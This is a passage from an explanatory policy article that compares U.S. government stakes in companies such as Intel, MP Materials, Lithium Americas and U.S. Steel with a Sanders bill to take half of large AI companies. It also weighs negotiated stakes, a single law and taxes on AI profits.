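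The government may have caused some of that rise. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Lutnick called other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. So officials can actively promote a company even when the government's stake is formally passive. Sales that Intel gains this way may also come at the expense of a chipmaker in which the public has no stake.

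Nobody has received a check from the Intel gain. The government would have to sell shares to collect it, and a large sale could push the price down. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals at the Council on Foreign Relations, said on the podcast that officials are giving very little attention to how they will eventually sell the shares.

The legal basis for the Intel stake is also disputed. The administration relied on the CHIPS Act, but the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the deal argue that Congress must specifically authorize the government to become part owner of a publicly traded company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would set rules for such investments and, according to Patterson, would approve existing ones retroactively. Axios expects a deal with the AI labs to need an act of Congress. The Commerce Department could offer Intel a grant in exchange for stock, but it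 has no similar program for OpenAI.

### Loans and partnerships

A loan does not normally make the lender an owner. The lender gets back only its money and interest if the borrower succeeds, but can lose most of the loan if the borrower fails. Hillman therefore argues that taxpayers who take such risks should sometimes get a share of the gains. When the government helped rescue Chrysler in 1980, it received warrants, which are rights to buy stock at a fixed price, and later made a good profit on them.

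Lithium Americas, one of the borrowers on Su's list, shows how the government can use a loan to obtain a stake. The company is building a lithium mine in Nevada with a $2.26 billion loan from the Energy Department. In 2025 the administration renegotiated the terms before paying out any money, and obtained warrants for 5 percent of the company and 5 percent of its mining venture with General Motors. Lithium Americas, which needed the loan to build the mine, agreed. The government's power over the project comes mainly from its role as lender, which lets it attach conditions to payments and claim assets after a default.

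Partnerships combine several kinds of support. MP Materials operates the only rare earth mine in the United States, and rare earths go into magnets for cars, missiles and aircraft. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred stock and to guarantee it a minimum price for ten years and a buyer for all the magnets from a planned factory. In return, the department received a stake of about 15 percent, which made it the largest shareholder, and a supply of magnets that doesn't depend on China.

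MP Materials wanted this deal, and its share price rose by about half on the day of the announcement. The government's influence comes less from its votes than from its role as the company's guarantor. But the price guarantee also means that the government, unlike an ordinary shareholder, has to make up the difference if rare earth prices fall.

The government can partner with a company without first taking shares in it. In October 2025 the government agreed to help Westinghouse and its owners with financing, land and permits for $80 billion of nuclear reactors. If the reactors go ahead, the government will be entitled to a fifth of what Westinghouse pays its owners above $17.5 billion.

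### Charging for permission

In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for permission to export them. The government gave the companies no money and received no shares or votes in either. It would collect nothing if China stopped buying the chips.

Nvidia and AMD consented to the arrangement, but refusing would have meant giving up the sales. Its legal basis is also weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and Congress has barred the government from charging fees for export license applications. The companies had little reason to challenge an arrangement that let them back into a huge market.

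U.S. Steel's golden share is almost the reverse, because it gives the government a great deal of control and no money. A golden share carries special powers, whatever its financial value. The government required one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It paid nothing for the share, which lets the president appoint a director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending jobs abroad. Schena lists U.S. Steel among the government's stock investments, but the golden share pays no dividends and has no resale value.

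The golden share has already had an effect. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after Lutnick reportedly warned that the government would use its veto. The government needed only one share for this power because the agreement specified which decisions required the president's approval.

Sanders argues that the public needs votes to stop dangerous AI. Congress could instead require each large AI developer to issue a golden share with a veto over certain decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed a safety test. Existing owners would keep their percentage stakes and their claim on profits. But the public would get no money, and whoever controlled the veto could misuse it, as could whoever controlled the public's votes under the bill.

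### China and Britain

The Chinese government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade, partly through venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. It pays for these stakes and often gets some say in the companies' decisions, according to Su.

She also cites a finding that, among Chinese AI firms that raised venture capital from both the government and private investors, the government invested first in 71 percent. The finding excludes firms with only one kind of backing, so it doesn't show what proportion of all Chinese AI firms the government funds. It also doesn't show how large the government's stakes are.

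Su suggests that government investment may act as a signal to private investors. That is plausible, but the order of the investments can't prove it. Government funds may have found promising firms early, and private investors might have backed the same firms anyway.

Britain launched a £500 million (about $675 million) fund in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. The entire fund could have bought 0.07 percent of Anthropic at its June valuation of $965 billion. The fund is more like the U.S. government's investments in quantum computing start-ups than like the Sanders bill, which seeks a share of AI companies that are already enormous.

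### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Did the company agree? | What the government gives | What it gets | Votes or control | Who gets any returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | No | Nothing | 50% of each covered company | Half the votes, plus directors | The public, if Congress approves spending |
| OpenAI's offer | Yes | Nothing | 5% | Undecided | The public, by a method not yet chosen |
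| Intel | Yes | $8.9 billion | 9.9% | Votes with the board on most matters | The government |
| Lithium Americas | Yes, to get its loan | $2.26 billion loan | Interest and 5% stakes | A lender's conditions | The government |
| MP Materials | Yes | $400 million, a price guarantee and orders | About 15% | Largest shareholder | The government |
| Nvidia and AMD | Yes, to get licenses | Permission to export | 15% of some sales in China | None | The government |
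| U.S. Steel | Yes, to get approval | Permission for the takeover | One golden share | Vetoes and one director | Nobody |
| Chinese state funds | Yes | Public money | Varies | Often some say in decisions | State funds |
| British fund | Yes | Up to £500 million in total | Varies | Varies | The government |

The bill is the only one of these arrangements that would take both a large share of the profits and substantial control, and the only one that companies could not refuse. Hillman's team counts 30 federal deals announced since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion in total. Sanders expects $7 trillion for the Fund, more than 250 times as much.

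The government has owned larger stakes in individual companies than the 50 percent the bill proposes. After the 2008 financial crisis, it held about 60 percent of General Motors. Congress had approved the rescue money, GM would probably have collapsed without it, and the government sold its last shares around 2013. The Sanders Fund, by contrast, would take half of thriving companies and has no plan to sell its shares.

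### The case for one law

No single law or common set of rules covers Trump's deals, which Commerce, Defense, Energy and a development finance agency negotiated separately. Hillman said he built his tracker because the details were scattered and hard to find. Schena notes that the income goes back to the government with no purpose defined in advance. Officials therefore don't have to spend AI profits on workers who lose their jobs to AI.

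A single law could fix much of this. The Sanders bill, for example, has a payout rule, public votes and one rate for every covered company. Mallaby worries about deals that benefit the president's friends or family, and a fixed percentage leaves much less room for those.

Voluntary plans also run into trouble when some companies refuse to join. If OpenAI gave up 5 percent of its shares and Google gave up none, OpenAI's investors would pay for a public benefit that Google's investors did not. The government might also treat OpenAI better, so Google would have to either give up shares or accept a disadvantage. Altman's plan for every lab to contribute is fairer, but it probably needs a law to make reluctant labs join.

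Buying the shares would avoid that problem, but half of the covered companies would cost $7 trillion at the valuations behind Sanders' estimate. Prospect reports that economists on the left and right have warned that a US wealth fund would rely on borrowed money because the government already runs a deficit. A donation or a compulsory transfer would avoid that debt, but companies are very unlikely to donate a 50% stake.

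In a June 2026 survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. People answering a survey don't see the separation rules or the effect on their retirement accounts, so support might fall in a real debate.

None of these advantages depends on a 50 percent rate. A law could take 5 percent of every covered company, with or without voting rights. Based on Sanders' estimate of the companies' value, that stake would be worth $700 billion, and paying out 5 percent of its value each year would give each American about $103.

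### The case for negotiated stakes

A negotiated deal can give the public something it needs besides money. Hillman thinks the government should invest when an industry is strategically important and private investors won't provide enough capital. MP Materials meets both criteria, since the country needs rare earths and Chinese competition makes mining them at home unattractive. The government's money can then persuade private investors to join, whereas a compulsory transfer would make them more cautious.

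When the government and a company agree on a stake, they can also tailor the terms, since a steel plant and a chip factory need different conditions. Agreement also greatly reduces the risk of a lawsuit over seized property. The government can also invest in a company while promising not to run it, as it did with Intel. That promise protects other shareholders from some political decisions, though Lutnick's phone calls suggest that it protects them less than it appears to.

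The leading AI developers fit Hillman's test poorly. They are strategically important, but they have raised vast sums from private investors, so it is hard to argue that they need government capital. Hillman has described a stake in OpenAI as closer to political insurance for the company than to industrial policy. A gift of shares raises a similar concern, because the government would be accepting something valuable from a company it regulates.

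Consent is less meaningful when the government can block a company's sales or its takeover. Nvidia and U.S. Steel both agreed to their terms, but Nvidia needed the government's approval for its sales and U.S. Steel needed it for its takeover. AI companies now need officials' permission to release some of their models, so a "voluntary" stake could easily become a condition of getting that permission. An act of Congress would at least make the condition public and apply it equally.

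Critics on the right object to both approaches. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Axios reports that he has also cautioned against government stakes in big AI companies generally, partly because of what Democrats could do with them.

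Congress could share AI's profits without owning stock by taxing companies' pre-tax income or charging for each token, the small unit of text that models process. The government could use a cash tax to fund checks or job training without having to sell stock, and safety decisions would stay with regulators. The tax would collect less from companies that are growing fast but not yet profitable, unless it fell on sales or usage. A small stake without votes would gain more from that growth, but on the estimate above it would pay each American only about $100 a year. Mallaby calculated that dividing 5 percent of the 12 largest AI companies among Americans under 18 would give each a one-time payment of a little under $20,000. He thought even this more generous sum was far too little to make up for a career that AI had badly damaged.
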